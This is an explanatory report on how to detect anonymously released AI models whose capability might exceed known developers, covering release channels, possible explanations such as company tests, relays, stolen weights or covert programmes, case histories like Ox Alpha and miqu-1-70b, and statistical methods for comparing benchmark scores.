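# Detecting unattributed AI model releases whose capability exceeds known developers

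## What an unattributed release is and what could explain one

An unattributed release is an AI model that outsiders can use although nobody has credibly said in public who developed it. Most appear under a codename on a gateway, a service that passes users' requests to models run by many companies. On 20 August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on one such gateway, OpenRouter. It was free, it accepted text, images and video, and its listing said only that its developer was a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous. Patrick Collison, whose payments company Stripe had just agreed to buy OpenRouter, called the model "very impressive", and developers guessed at who had made it, with some pointing to China, as the Hindustan Times reported. Nobody claimed the model until six days after it appeared, when the Beijing company Z.ai said it was the developer.

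During those six days, an outsider could have asked who made Ox Alpha and whether any known developer was able to make it. It is possible to answer one question without answering the other. If nobody can tell whether a model comes from Z.ai or one of its rivals, but a dozen companies have already reached similar scores, not knowing who made it matters little. But if the model beats everything those companies have shown, and none of them seems to own enough hardware to have trained it, its developer may be somebody whom no government or researcher was watching.

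### Weights, APIs, tokens and training compute

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The finished file of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. The file can be very large. Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model from early 2026, had one trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral*.

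Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. An API user sees the answers and some billing data but never the weights. Models on gateways are usually offered this way, so an investigator has to study them without inspecting the weights.

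The billing data include the number of tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers build different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, so the same long passage will usually produce different counts with two unrelated models. The count is therefore a useful clue to a model's family.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to set a model's weights. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, by the number of training tokens, and then by six. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, lists 18 billion active parameters (out of 320 billion) and 30 trillion training tokens. By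 that rule, training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Around three thousand Nvidia H100 chips could do that in a month at 40% of their peak speed. Many companies can afford this, but far fewer could have made a model that needed a hundred times more compute.

### Two conditions for an alert

An alert worth raising needs two conditions together:

- the release is unattributed;
- it is a capability outlier, meaning that its measured ability is higher than the known developers would be expected to reach, given their published models and their compute.

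Anonymity alone is not unusual. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 anonymous releases from nine vendors in 2025 and 2026. The motives are mostly commercial. Programmers who don't know who made a model judge it on its work, and a company can withdraw a disappointing model without embarrassment. Anonymity also helps Chinese companies reach programmers abroad, who may ignore a release from a firm they have heard of but never used, yet will try a free model with a mysterious codename, according to the news site 凤凰网 in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). A long period without attribution is not alarming either. A model called Big Pickle has been available since November 2025 on OpenCode Zen, a service for programmers, and still had no named maker when Xi checked in late August 2026. Xi tentatively guessed that it was an ordinary member of Z.ai's GLM-5 family.

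The word "credibly" in the definition excludes a model's own claims about who made it. When users asked Hunter Alpha about its creator, it replied that it knew only its name, its size and the length of text it could handle. Users tried some 300 times to trick Ox Alpha into naming its maker and got no believable answer. Xi notes that locally run copies of a model from the same family have wrongly called themselves Claude, Anthropic's model.

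High scores are just as common. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The newsletter writer thezvi had written in *AI #192* that Carbon looked like a large leap over a Google model only two weeks older. Neither jump set off a search for a hidden programme, because both models' developers were known.

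Known developers also hold unreleased models that perform better than the public frontier, meaning the best performance among models that outsiders can test. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but refused to release it to the public, offering it instead to a small group of organisations for cybersecurity testing. If Mythos had appeared on a gateway under a codename, it might well have beaten every public model despite coming from one of the best-known companies in the field. A score therefore shows that a model exceeds known developers' capability only if it beats the public frontier by more than the measurement error plus any lead those developers hold in unreleased models, which outsiders can only estimate.

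Ox Alpha was anonymous, but there is no good evidence that its capability exceeded that of known developers' models. The same is true of Union Alpha, which OpenRouter listed in September 2026 with a promise of "frontier-level performance". 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* pointed out that no benchmark results accompanied the promise. One group of users ran 157 tests of their own, and Union Alpha passed 136, one fewer than a Qwen model they could run locally.

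### Seven explanations and what each predicts

An anonymous model that seems more capable than known developers' models has at least seven possible explanations. They differ in what an observer should find when examining the channel through which the model was released, its fingerprint, and the compute behind it. A fingerprint here is any measurable trait of the model or its serving stack (the software and hardware that turn a request into an answer) that helps to tell one model from another.

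| Explanation | Channel | Fingerprint | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test by a known company | Gateway or ranking site, a codename, a free trial that ends in an announcement | Matches the company's published models | Within the company's known means |
| Ordinary but little-known company | The same commercial channels | New, or partly borrowed from an open-weight model | Moderate; perhaps rented |
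| Modified or distilled version of a known model | Uploaded weights or a cheap API | Strong traces of the parent model, or the habits of the model it learned from | Small beside the original's |
| Relay to someone else's model | API only | Belongs to the other model, or changes between requests | None for training |
| Leaked or stolen weights | File-sharing site, throwaway account or private service | Matches a known developer, perhaps in a version it never released | The victim's for training; the thief needs only enough to run the model |
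| Undeclared state or private programme | No settled pattern: a leak, a trial, a sale or a show of strength | Matches nothing, or contains parts copied from open models | Large, and missing from every public account |
| Inflated score or hoax | Screenshots, self-reported results, files that do not work | None, or that of an ordinary model | No more than an ordinary model needs |

Under four of the seven explanations, the model's fingerprint would point to a known developer. If a test ties an anonymous model to Z.ai's GLM family, Z.ai may be trying out a new product. Someone else may equally have retrained Z.ai's open weights, stolen a file of model weights, or set up a service that passes requests to Z.ai's API. Investigators have to distinguish these cases using the release channel, the compute involved, and simple checks such as whether the supposed developer denies making the model.

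The cases so far favour the ordinary explanation that a company is testing a model. Xi had both a known maker and a record of the specifications at launch for ten of his cases, and the makers were OpenAI, xAI, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Nvidia and Mistral. However, this sample is biased towards harmless releases because it excludes any release whose maker never came forward.

Unattributed models from lesser-known developers are confusing mainly because observers consider too few possible sources. Many users thought Hunter Alpha was the next model from DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up, but it came from Xiaomi, which is best known for phones. Sea, a Singapore group whose main business is games and online shopping, has also launched a model without claiming it at first. Observers who consider only five or six famous developers will quite often see models that seem impossible to explain.

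A modified model is built from someone else's weights, which the new developer may train further, merge with others or compress. In distillation, a developer instead trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which passes on abilities and habits without copying weights. Both methods cost far less than building the original model, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has a large hidden data centre. But the result can usually be expected to have about the same general ability as the original, so a wide lead over every known model would count against this explanation.

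Relays are surprisingly common. Xi cites an audit of unofficial resellers by Zhang and colleagues in which 45.83% of checks failed to find the famous model that the reseller advertised. Relays can also be accidental. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that the hosting company Novita admitted a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API for more than five months.

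A simple relay cannot score above the model it relays, but a panel, in which one model combines the answers of several others, might. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), written for OpenRouter about one of its own products, claims that panels "consistently outperform" single models on a test of deep research. If that holds up elsewhere, somebody could assemble an apparent outlier from models that anyone can buy. A website of unknown ownership under the name Union Alpha describes the model of that name as a panel, but nothing confirms this. One tester found Union Alpha extremely slow, which fits a panel and an overloaded server equally well.

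Unlike the other explanations, theft can account for a model far ahead of the public frontier without a new developer behind it. The thief has the trained model without paying to train it, so an observer should expect to see a very capable model offered by somebody who shows no sign of having been able to train it. A relay produces the same mismatch, but a thief can keep serving the model after the original developer cuts off all suspicious API customers.

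An undeclared programme is the explanation that most worries governments, but a secret programme has little reason to let outsiders test its model. It might release the model by accident, through a defector, to raise money, or to show a rival what it can do. A programme that keeps its model private will not trigger this kind of alert, however capable the model is.

Hoaxes take less ingenuity. In autumn 2026, a collection of files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, circulated as a snapshot from the training of the next Mythos. According to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, the files were fake and probably contained random numbers, since their contents could be regenerated from the file names. An inflated score is harder to expose because the model works and only the claim about it is false.

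These explanations can combine. For example, a state programme might begin with stolen weights, or an ordinary company test might come with an exaggerated score.

### Why governments might care

The broadest concern is strategic surprise. Governments base policy on estimates of what rivals and companies can do, and a real outlier with no known maker would mean those governments had missed something large. Theft is a narrower concern. Someone who steals a model's weights can use its abilities without the limits the developer placed on its own service, such as refusals and user monitoring.

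Export controls are another reason. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and an outlier from a developer under those restrictions would suggest that the developer had obtained restricted chips, that Chinese chips were better than the US government believed, or that the developer had learned to train with fewer advanced chips. Each would call for a different response. News Anyway reports that Z.ai said all traffic in the Ox Alpha test ran on Chinese chips. That statement is about the chips used to respond to users and doesn't specify which chips were used to train the model.

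If states ever agree to limit AI development, an unexplained model could be evidence that one of them is cheating. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is a state that spends billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on evading inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how likely secret projects are and how governments could find them.

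No government, company or institute appears to have published a design for an alert for anonymous models with unusually high capability, or to have said that it runs one. The closest proposals aim to detect a project before it has a model to release. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists protected channels for whistleblowers, interception of communications, and sting operations against researchers willing to join a covert project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections, satellite images and open sources such as social media posts. Xi's method examines the model itself to try to identify its maker, but does not test whether known developers could have built it. OpenRouter has said that it will permanently adopt a testing method from the security company Dragos, which plants traceable links and decoy passwords in requests to catch providers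 that leak the requests or forward them elsewhere. This method would expose some relays, but would help little with the other possible explanations for an unattributed release.

There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an anonymous release that came from an undeclared programme. This is only weak evidence that no release has come from one, because at most a few dozen releases have received any careful study, some still have no known maker, and an intelligence service that traced one to a secret laboratory would have good reasons to keep quiet.

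## Where anonymous models appear and who knows their makers

Anonymous models reach the public through gateways, coding tools, sites that rank models and file hosts. The operators of these services usually know more about the supplier than users do, but how much more depends on the service. A company that forwards requests to a model has to know which server to send them to, while a file host may have only the uploader's email address and some login records.

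### Gateways

Most of the best-known codenames have appeared on OpenRouter, where Xi counted 422 models in the catalogue on 23 August 2026.

That month, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page showed how much text the model accepted, that it was free, how fast and reliable it was, and which programs sent it the most tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, ranked third with 1.52 billion. The page identified the provider only as "Stealth", as did OpenRouter's *Union Alpha compared to other AI models*.

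OpenRouter itself must know more than that. To carry an anonymous model, it needs the address of a working server, credentials for using it, and a contact for when the server fails. The supplier also has to decide how it will treat users' data, and OpenRouter has separate terms for stealth models. The statement on the Ox Alpha page that the provider chose anonymity also implies that OpenRouter dealt with an identifiable party.

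However, knowing the supplier doesn't always mean knowing who trained the model. A reseller or front company could accept the same terms and provide the address of a server in a rented data centre. Payment records are often the best evidence of who is behind a business, but they may not exist for a free model, because the gateway has no revenue to pass on and so may have no reason to ask for bank details. Every anonymous release in Xi's validation work was free, so there is no comparable evidence on paid ones.

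Gateway labels can also mislead. When Owl Alpha appeared in April 2026, OpenRouter showed its own name where a model's author normally goes, so a reader who took the label literally would have credited the wrong company. By August, OpenRouter had moved such models under a separate "stealth" heading and stated that it was not the developer, owner or provider of Ox Alpha.

A supplier who chooses a gateway probably wants many programmers to try the model quickly and expects to sell it through an API later. But at least one outside company will then hold some record of the arrangement, which is a drawback for an undeclared state programme, although a front company would reduce it.

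OpenRouter is only one of several routing services. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) mentions LiteLLM, whose software lets businesses build and manage their own routing systems. If someone offered an anonymous model privately to a few companies that route their own requests, no central operator would see it.

### Coding tools

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software with little supervision. Its Zen service supplies the models. Much like a gateway, OpenCode has to connect to an anonymous supplier's server and agree with the supplier on how much traffic to send. In August 2026 it told users that Ox Alpha would be free for a week with almost unlimited use and quoted the provider's daily capacity, so it had evidently discussed traffic with the provider.

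Outsiders can see less on Zen than on OpenRouter. When Xi tried to identify the Zen model Big Pickle, the service did not give him usable token counts, and he had to stop halfway through his four-stage method. A supplier who wanted to avoid identification might prefer such a channel. It also has a commercial attraction, because coding agents produce long sessions of real work, from which a developer can learn much more about a model than from short questions.

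Big Pickle is the longest-running unexplained case on record. OpenCode Zen's catalogue had one place for a stealth model. Code Supernova held it from 2 October 2025 until Big Pickle replaced it on 18 November, 283 days before Xi's check on 28 August 2026.

Xi tentatively links Big Pickle to Z.ai's GLM-5 family, mainly because Big Pickle, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 all accept 200,000 tokens at once. But Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, about three months after Big Pickle appeared. Either Z.ai was testing an early version for an unusually long time, or OpenCode changed the model behind the name, or the guess is wrong. GLM-4.6, which Z.ai released in September 2025, also accepts 200,000 tokens and would fit the dates better. A codename that stays in a catalogue for nine months may also refer to several models in turn.

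### Blind comparison sites

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, enter a request and see answers from two unnamed models. They vote for the better answer and then see the models' names. Arena turns the votes into a ranking. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames, and visitors see only the codenames of these models after voting. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs similar votes on generated images and video.

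The operator of such a site has to connect to the developer's server and privately record which codename belongs to which entry, or the votes would be useless. Visitors receive no billing data and usually can't choose which model answers. They may have to vote many times before the codename comes up again, so collecting enough answers for a fingerprint is slow.

A well-known example began in late April 2024, when a strong model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the site and disappeared within days. Two models with similar names followed in May. On 13 May, an OpenAI researcher announced that one of them, im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot, was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that day.

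Developers may enter many versions of a model and release only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Arena by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. At most a few of those could have become products. Because established companies routinely leave codenames unclaimed, an unclaimed codename on a comparison site is weak evidence of a hidden developer.

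### Repositories and torrents

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload model weights. The company can see the account's email address and login IP addresses, but it doesn't need a contract with the uploader and doesn't pay them. The public sees the account name, the files and any description the uploader wrote. Unlike API users, people who download the model can inspect its weights and keep using it after the uploader disappears.

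An account name or page title is weak evidence of who made a model. During the Ox Alpha affair, someone created a Hugging Face page called *ox alpha* that described the model as an internal experiment that had become public before any announcement. Nothing on the page linked it to Z.ai, and anyone could have copied its technical details from OpenRouter. Z.ai later gave a different account, describing the release as a deliberate preview.

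A torrent lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there may be no operator. Somebody posts a short link, and the file stays available for as long as anyone shares it. Participants can see one another's network addresses, which may help an investigator find the first person to share the file, unless that person used a rented server to hide their own address.

A torrent doesn't show that a release was unauthorised. Mistral, a French developer, published its first model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link from its own account. The use of its own account usefully distinguished this release from one six months earlier, when an unknown person used a torrent to spread Meta's LLaMA weights, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers.

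#### miqu-1-70b

The clearest case of an anonymous release that came from a leak is miqu-1-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model that an account called miqudev uploaded to Hugging Face on 28 January 2024. The uploader provided only quantized versions, which are compressed by storing each weight with fewer digits, and did not say how the model was trained. Users found that it did better than most open-weight models of the time on several tests. Many suspected that Mistral had made it, partly because its answers resembled those of Mistral's models and "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantized".

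Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked the files. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its files. Mistral did not force the page offline, but Mensch suggested on it that the uploader might consider giving credit.

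Meta trained the original model and Mistral trained it further, so a correct answer to "who made it?" would have had to name both companies but not the leaker, who had trained nothing. The case also shows that an outsider can obtain unreleased weights without breaking into a laboratory if the laboratory has already given copies to customers.

#### Reflection 70B

The best-known dispute over whether a service was running the model it advertised involved Reflection 70B, although that model's maker was named from the start. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced it as the world's best open-weight model. He said he had made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on data from a small company called Glaive. If his claims were true, two small companies had overtaken far larger ones by cheaply modifying an existing model.

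Other people could not reproduce the scores. Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found they performed no better than the Llama model they were based on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private API, where the model did better. Users of an API that was supposed to be running Reflection then found signs that it was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One sign was that the answers seemed to leave out the word "Claude" even when a user asked for it.

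Shumer apologised within a week. In October Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, published a review in which he denied using Claude and attributed some of the inflated scores to an error in his testing code. His corrected scores were lower than those Shumer had announced. Nobody has publicly proved that there was a relay, but the gap between the weights and the API, whatever its cause, was enough for an outsider to reject the original claim. When a developer offers both, running the same tests on each is one of the easiest checks available.

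### Releases and their makers

The table lists selected cases from all of these channels. The last column shows the number of days between each model's appearance and a public statement of who made it.

| Codename | Appeared | Channel | Leading guesses | Maker and model | Days until the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miqu-1-70b | 28 January 2024 | Hugging Face | Mistral | Mistral, an early model based on Llama 2 (leaked) | 3 |
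| im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot | May 2024 | Chatbot Arena | OpenAI | OpenAI, GPT-4o | About 7 |
| Big Pickle | 18 November 2025 | OpenCode Zen | Z.ai, Anthropic | Unclaimed | More than 283 |
| Pony Alpha | Early February 2026 | OpenRouter | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Z.ai (Zhipu), GLM-5 | About 5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | OpenRouter | DeepSeek, Z.ai | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | About 7 |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April 2026 | OpenRouter | — | Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | Unclear |
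| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | OpenRouter, OpenCode | Z.ai, Microsoft | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 |
| Union Alpha | 16 September 2026 | OpenRouter | — | Unbiased, Pareto | 44 at most |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September 2026 | OpenRouter | — | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | 37 at most |

The upper limits for the last two come from a third-party copy of OpenRouter's *Stealth* page. The copy is dated 30 October 2026 and already named the makers of both models. Space Bunny Alpha was still the newest entry. The copy also described Ox Alpha as anonymous two months after Z.ai had claimed it, so a missing name on a page like this may mean only that nobody has updated the text.

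Two more Chinese companies have used codenames in the same way, Alibaba with HappyHorse and its affiliate Ant with Elephant Alpha. American and European companies did so earlier. Xi records that OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, xAI tested Grok 4 Fast as Sonoma Dusk Alpha, and Mistral tested Mistral Large 3 as Bert-Nebulon Alpha. Nvidia's Andromeda Alpha turned out to be Nemotron Nano 2 VL, a small model for images and text. An observer can't tell from a codename whether a model is large or important.

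#### Hunter Alpha

Two anonymous models, Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha, appeared on 11 March 2026. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) reported that the pair processed more than 160 billion tokens within a week, and that programmers' guesses about their identity were divided between DeepSeek's V4 and a new GLM model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

DeepSeek was an understandable guess. Programmers had been waiting months for V4 and expected something like a trillion-parameter model that accepted a million tokens at once. But these traits fitted any large Chinese developer with a similar plan. Xiaomi then launched MiMo-V2-Pro and said in its release material that Hunter Alpha had been an early anonymous version. Healer Alpha was the companion model, MiMo-V2-Omni, which also handles images, sound and video.

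The popular guess was that DeepSeek had made the model, but Xiaomi had made it. DeepSeek was already on every list of developers able to build large models, so anyone who kept such a list and believed the guess would not have known to add Xiaomi.

#### Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha was listed on a Thursday, and by Saturday the press was covering the search for its maker. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that the leading theory was Z.ai, because Z.ai had already tested GLM-5 anonymously as Pony Alpha. Someone else analysed the model's tokenizer and concluded that it belonged to Microsoft's MAI family. Google and Xiaomi were also suggested. NDTV Profit later reported that people on Chinese social media connected the name with a popular animated film about an ox.

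Discussion continued that weekend without agreement, and Andrew Curran, an analyst who follows AI releases, observed that people seemed "less sure of anything" than they had been the night before. But on Sunday 23 August Xi compared the model's settings and token counts with those of known models, and the results pointed to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 line. Two independent groups of volunteers also favoured the GLM family. These more careful testers correctly identified Z.ai using the tokenizer, which one analyst had earlier taken as evidence for Microsoft.

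On Wednesday 26 August, Z.ai confirmed in a blog post that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash and that the company had used OpenRouter and OpenCode to test the model and gather feedback, according to NDTV Profit. It also published the weights on Hugging Face.

A company could claim a popular anonymous model that it had not made, so a reveal needs checking too. After Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha, Xi repeated his measurements on the newly named model, both through OpenRouter and on Z.ai's own service, and the results matched those from the anonymous period. When he asked the named versions who made them, their replies gave Z.ai's GLM, whereas Ox Alpha's replies to the same requests had not included a maker's name. Z.ai had evidently suppressed the answer during the test.

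#### Union Alpha

Union Alpha is more relevant to the search for unknown developers than any other recent case, because the developer named as its maker was unfamiliar. Its entry in the 30 October copy of the OpenRouter page identifies the model as Pareto, made by a developer called Unbiased, and directs users to a new listing under that name. The entry gives no location, owners or staff for Unbiased and does not explain how the company produced the model. OpenRouter has its own product called the Pareto Code Router, which picks among coding models, but the shared word isn't evidence of a connection.

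The announcement identified the model's maker but did not establish whether a new developer had trained a strong model. If Unbiased did train one, observers should add it to their list of capable developers and look for the compute it used. Unbiased may instead have retrained an open-weight model or combined other companies' models.

The evidence on this is sparse and weak. The unofficial Union Alpha website described Union Alpha as a panel of models and listed an expected price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. The prices were the site's own estimates. If the description and the price were both right, the components must have been much cheaper than Opus 5, because a panel that called even one model at Opus 5's prices would lose money on every request.

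The site did not present Union Alpha as a capability outlier either. It gave the model a score of about 51% on a test of computer terminal work, compared with 54% to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Published weights, or a model card with the parameter count and the amount of training data, would do more to settle the matter. If neither is available, an investigator could check whether the model's fingerprint stays the same across many requests, as it should if one model is answering.

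### Why companies release anonymously

The best-documented motive for releasing a model anonymously, given by Z.ai, is to try it on real users before the launch. A free model on a busy gateway attracts a wide variety of requests in a few days, including long and badly written ones that a company's own testers might never think of. The company also learns whether its servers can handle the traffic.

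Anonymous releases also bring publicity, much of it because people don't know who made the model. Ox Alpha drew international press coverage before Z.ai had spent anything on an announcement, and NDTV Profit noted that the disclosure gave the company a new chance to show off its technology. A developer gets this benefit only if it eventually comes forward, so one that wants the credit has a strong reason to claim a successful model within days or weeks.

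A developer has less reason to claim an anonymous model that fails than one that succeeds, and some models leave the catalogue unclaimed. Xi examined one called Aurora after its removal but could not identify its maker, because too many models of the period shared its only recorded trait. He tentatively linked another, Cypher, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These may well be ordinary products that disappointed their developers, but outsiders cannot distinguish them from models whose makers had something to hide.

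Many users suspect that free models are a way to collect training data, but the published terms support this only in some cases. OpenRouter warned that Owl Alpha's provider might log requests and answers and use them to improve the model. It told users that Ox Alpha's provider would keep both but not train on them, and the terms for Union Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha also ruled out training. Users have no practical way to check such a promise when they don't know who made it. Constantin considered these terms more useful to readers than guesses about who had built Ox Alpha, since people were sending their work to a company they could not name.

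Anonymity may also bring in requests that a named company would never receive. A programmer whose employer forbids Chinese AI services might try Ox Alpha without realising the ban applied to it. There is no evidence that Z.ai intended this, but an intelligence service could see the same opportunity. A free coding model would let it see other people's software at little risk, and a modified open-weight model would be good enough for this, so it would not need a capability outlier.

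Big Pickle doesn't fit these motives well, since no launch followed and nobody has taken credit for it. The most plausible commercial reason for offering it is that a permanently free model, whoever makes it, brings programmers to OpenCode, which also sells paid models.

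## Measuring whether an unknown model exceeds the known frontier

The first claims about an anonymous model's ability usually come from programmers who have used it for a day or two, or from a single test run by one person. To find out whether the model is ahead of the known developers, an investigator has to test it alongside named models under the same conditions. The investigator then has to compare its lead with the usual gap between successive record holders, because a model that beats the old record by the usual amount is an ordinary release, regardless of who made it.

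### Choosing tests and models to compare

A test separates strong models best when they solve about half of it. The reason comes from item-response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many tests of AI agents, uses its simplest form, the Rasch model. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty β, the probability that the model solves the task is

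P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit better would solve 73% of such tasks. A tester with a hundred tasks would notice that difference. On a test so easy that the weaker model scores 95%, the same improvement raises the score only to 98%, which could easily be luck.

The tasks should be new, so that no model can have seen them in training, and a program should grade the answers. The unknown model and the named ones should run in the same harness, the software that gives a model its task, lets it use tools and collects its answer. They should also have the same number of attempts and a comparable effort setting, which controls how long a model works before it answers.

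DeepSWE, a programming test from the company Datacurve, meets most of these conditions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Programs check whether the finished software behaves correctly. Each model attempts every task four times in the same harness without internet access, and each effort setting gets a separate entry.

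### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can measure how far ahead a model is overall. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one number per model, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Few models have been run on exactly the same set of tests, but many have some tests in common. The method uses these overlaps to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a score of 60% on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

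A point on this scale has no practical meaning of its own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off of combining so many tests. The main alternative, the testing organisation METR's time horizon, is easier to interpret because it gives the length of task that a model can complete half the time. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit.

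The ECI is useful for finding outliers because its record has risen at a fairly steady rate, although the method uses no information about dates. Epoch's published values include these:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data to December 2025 and estimated growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. The largest steps between successive record holders were about six points, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. They came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

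Epoch can't score an anonymous model until somebody has tested it, but an investigator can estimate its ECI value by comparing it with named models. Suppose two named models with ECI values of 155 and 165 solve 40% and 60% of a new set of 200 tasks, and the anonymous model solves 75%. The Rasch model measures ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. The named models are 0.81 apart on that scale, which corresponds to their ten-point gap in ECI. The anonymous model is 0.69 above the better of them, which puts it at about 173.5. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 170 to 177, and errors in the named models' ECI values would widen it.

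If growth continued at 15 points a year after GPT-6 Astra, the trend would have reached about 169.5 by early November 2026. The imaginary model is four points above that, with an error of about four points, so it is not an outlier. An investigator could be fairly sure that a model's true lead exceeded the largest historical step only if its measured lead were about ten points. In November 2026 that would mean an ECI of about 180, a jump equal to eight months of progress.

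Evaluators should compare an unknown model's score with the trend as well as the last record, because the record may be old. A model that beat a six-month-old record by six points would be slightly below trend.

Ten points is only a working figure, and it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. *Messier* offers some support for the order, since a simple Rasch fit to its own data ranked 74 models much as Epoch did, but it compared only the ranks and not the size of the gaps. A single number also hides uneven ability, so a model could be far ahead in one field and still have an unremarkable index score.

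Scores must also come from the same version of a benchmark to be comparable. Qubrid, a company that hosts AI models, reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the index in September. SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that a comparison Xiaomi cited that month gave GLM-5.3 a score of 45. An investigator who compared a new model's score on one version with an old model's score on the other could see a 15-point gap even if the models were equally capable.

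### Ox Alpha's eight out of ten

The most widely repeated evidence that Ox Alpha was exceptional came from tests that Ben Davis, an independent researcher, published on 21 August 2026, a day after the model appeared. The closest account is 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*. Ox Alpha passed 8 of 10 DeepSWE tasks (80%). The figures for its rivals were 65% for Claude Fable 5, 62% for both GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

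Press accounts disagree about which rival models were in the test. Business Today named GLM-5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are older models, but gave the same percentages as other accounts, so it probably shortened the names. It also called the test independent in one sentence and "vendor-presented" in the next. It may have confused the developer's site with an unofficial Ox Alpha website, which would be an easy mistake. Build Fast with AI's *Ox Alpha Review* (2026) credited the unofficial site with publishing the results.

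It is also unclear how similar the conditions were. 李 says that the number of runs differed between models, while MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, says that all the scores were for the same ten tasks. Both appear to be right, because the published percentages fit four attempts at each of ten tasks. Successes of 26, 25 and 21 out of 40 are 65%, 62.5% and 52.5%, which match the published figures if rounded down. Davis therefore seems to have compared one attempt per task by Ox Alpha with four by each rival.

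The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample. For a share p of n tasks, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

A score of eight out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%, which includes the scores of all four rivals. A model that solves 65% of such tasks in the long run would still get at least eight out of ten about a quarter of the time. If the true rates were 80% and 65%, a tester would need about 140 separate tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though repeated attempts at the same tasks would lower that number somewhat. MindStudio repeated Davis's warning about variance but added that a lead of more than 15 points was hard to dismiss as noise, even though 15 points on a ten-task test is only one and a half tasks.

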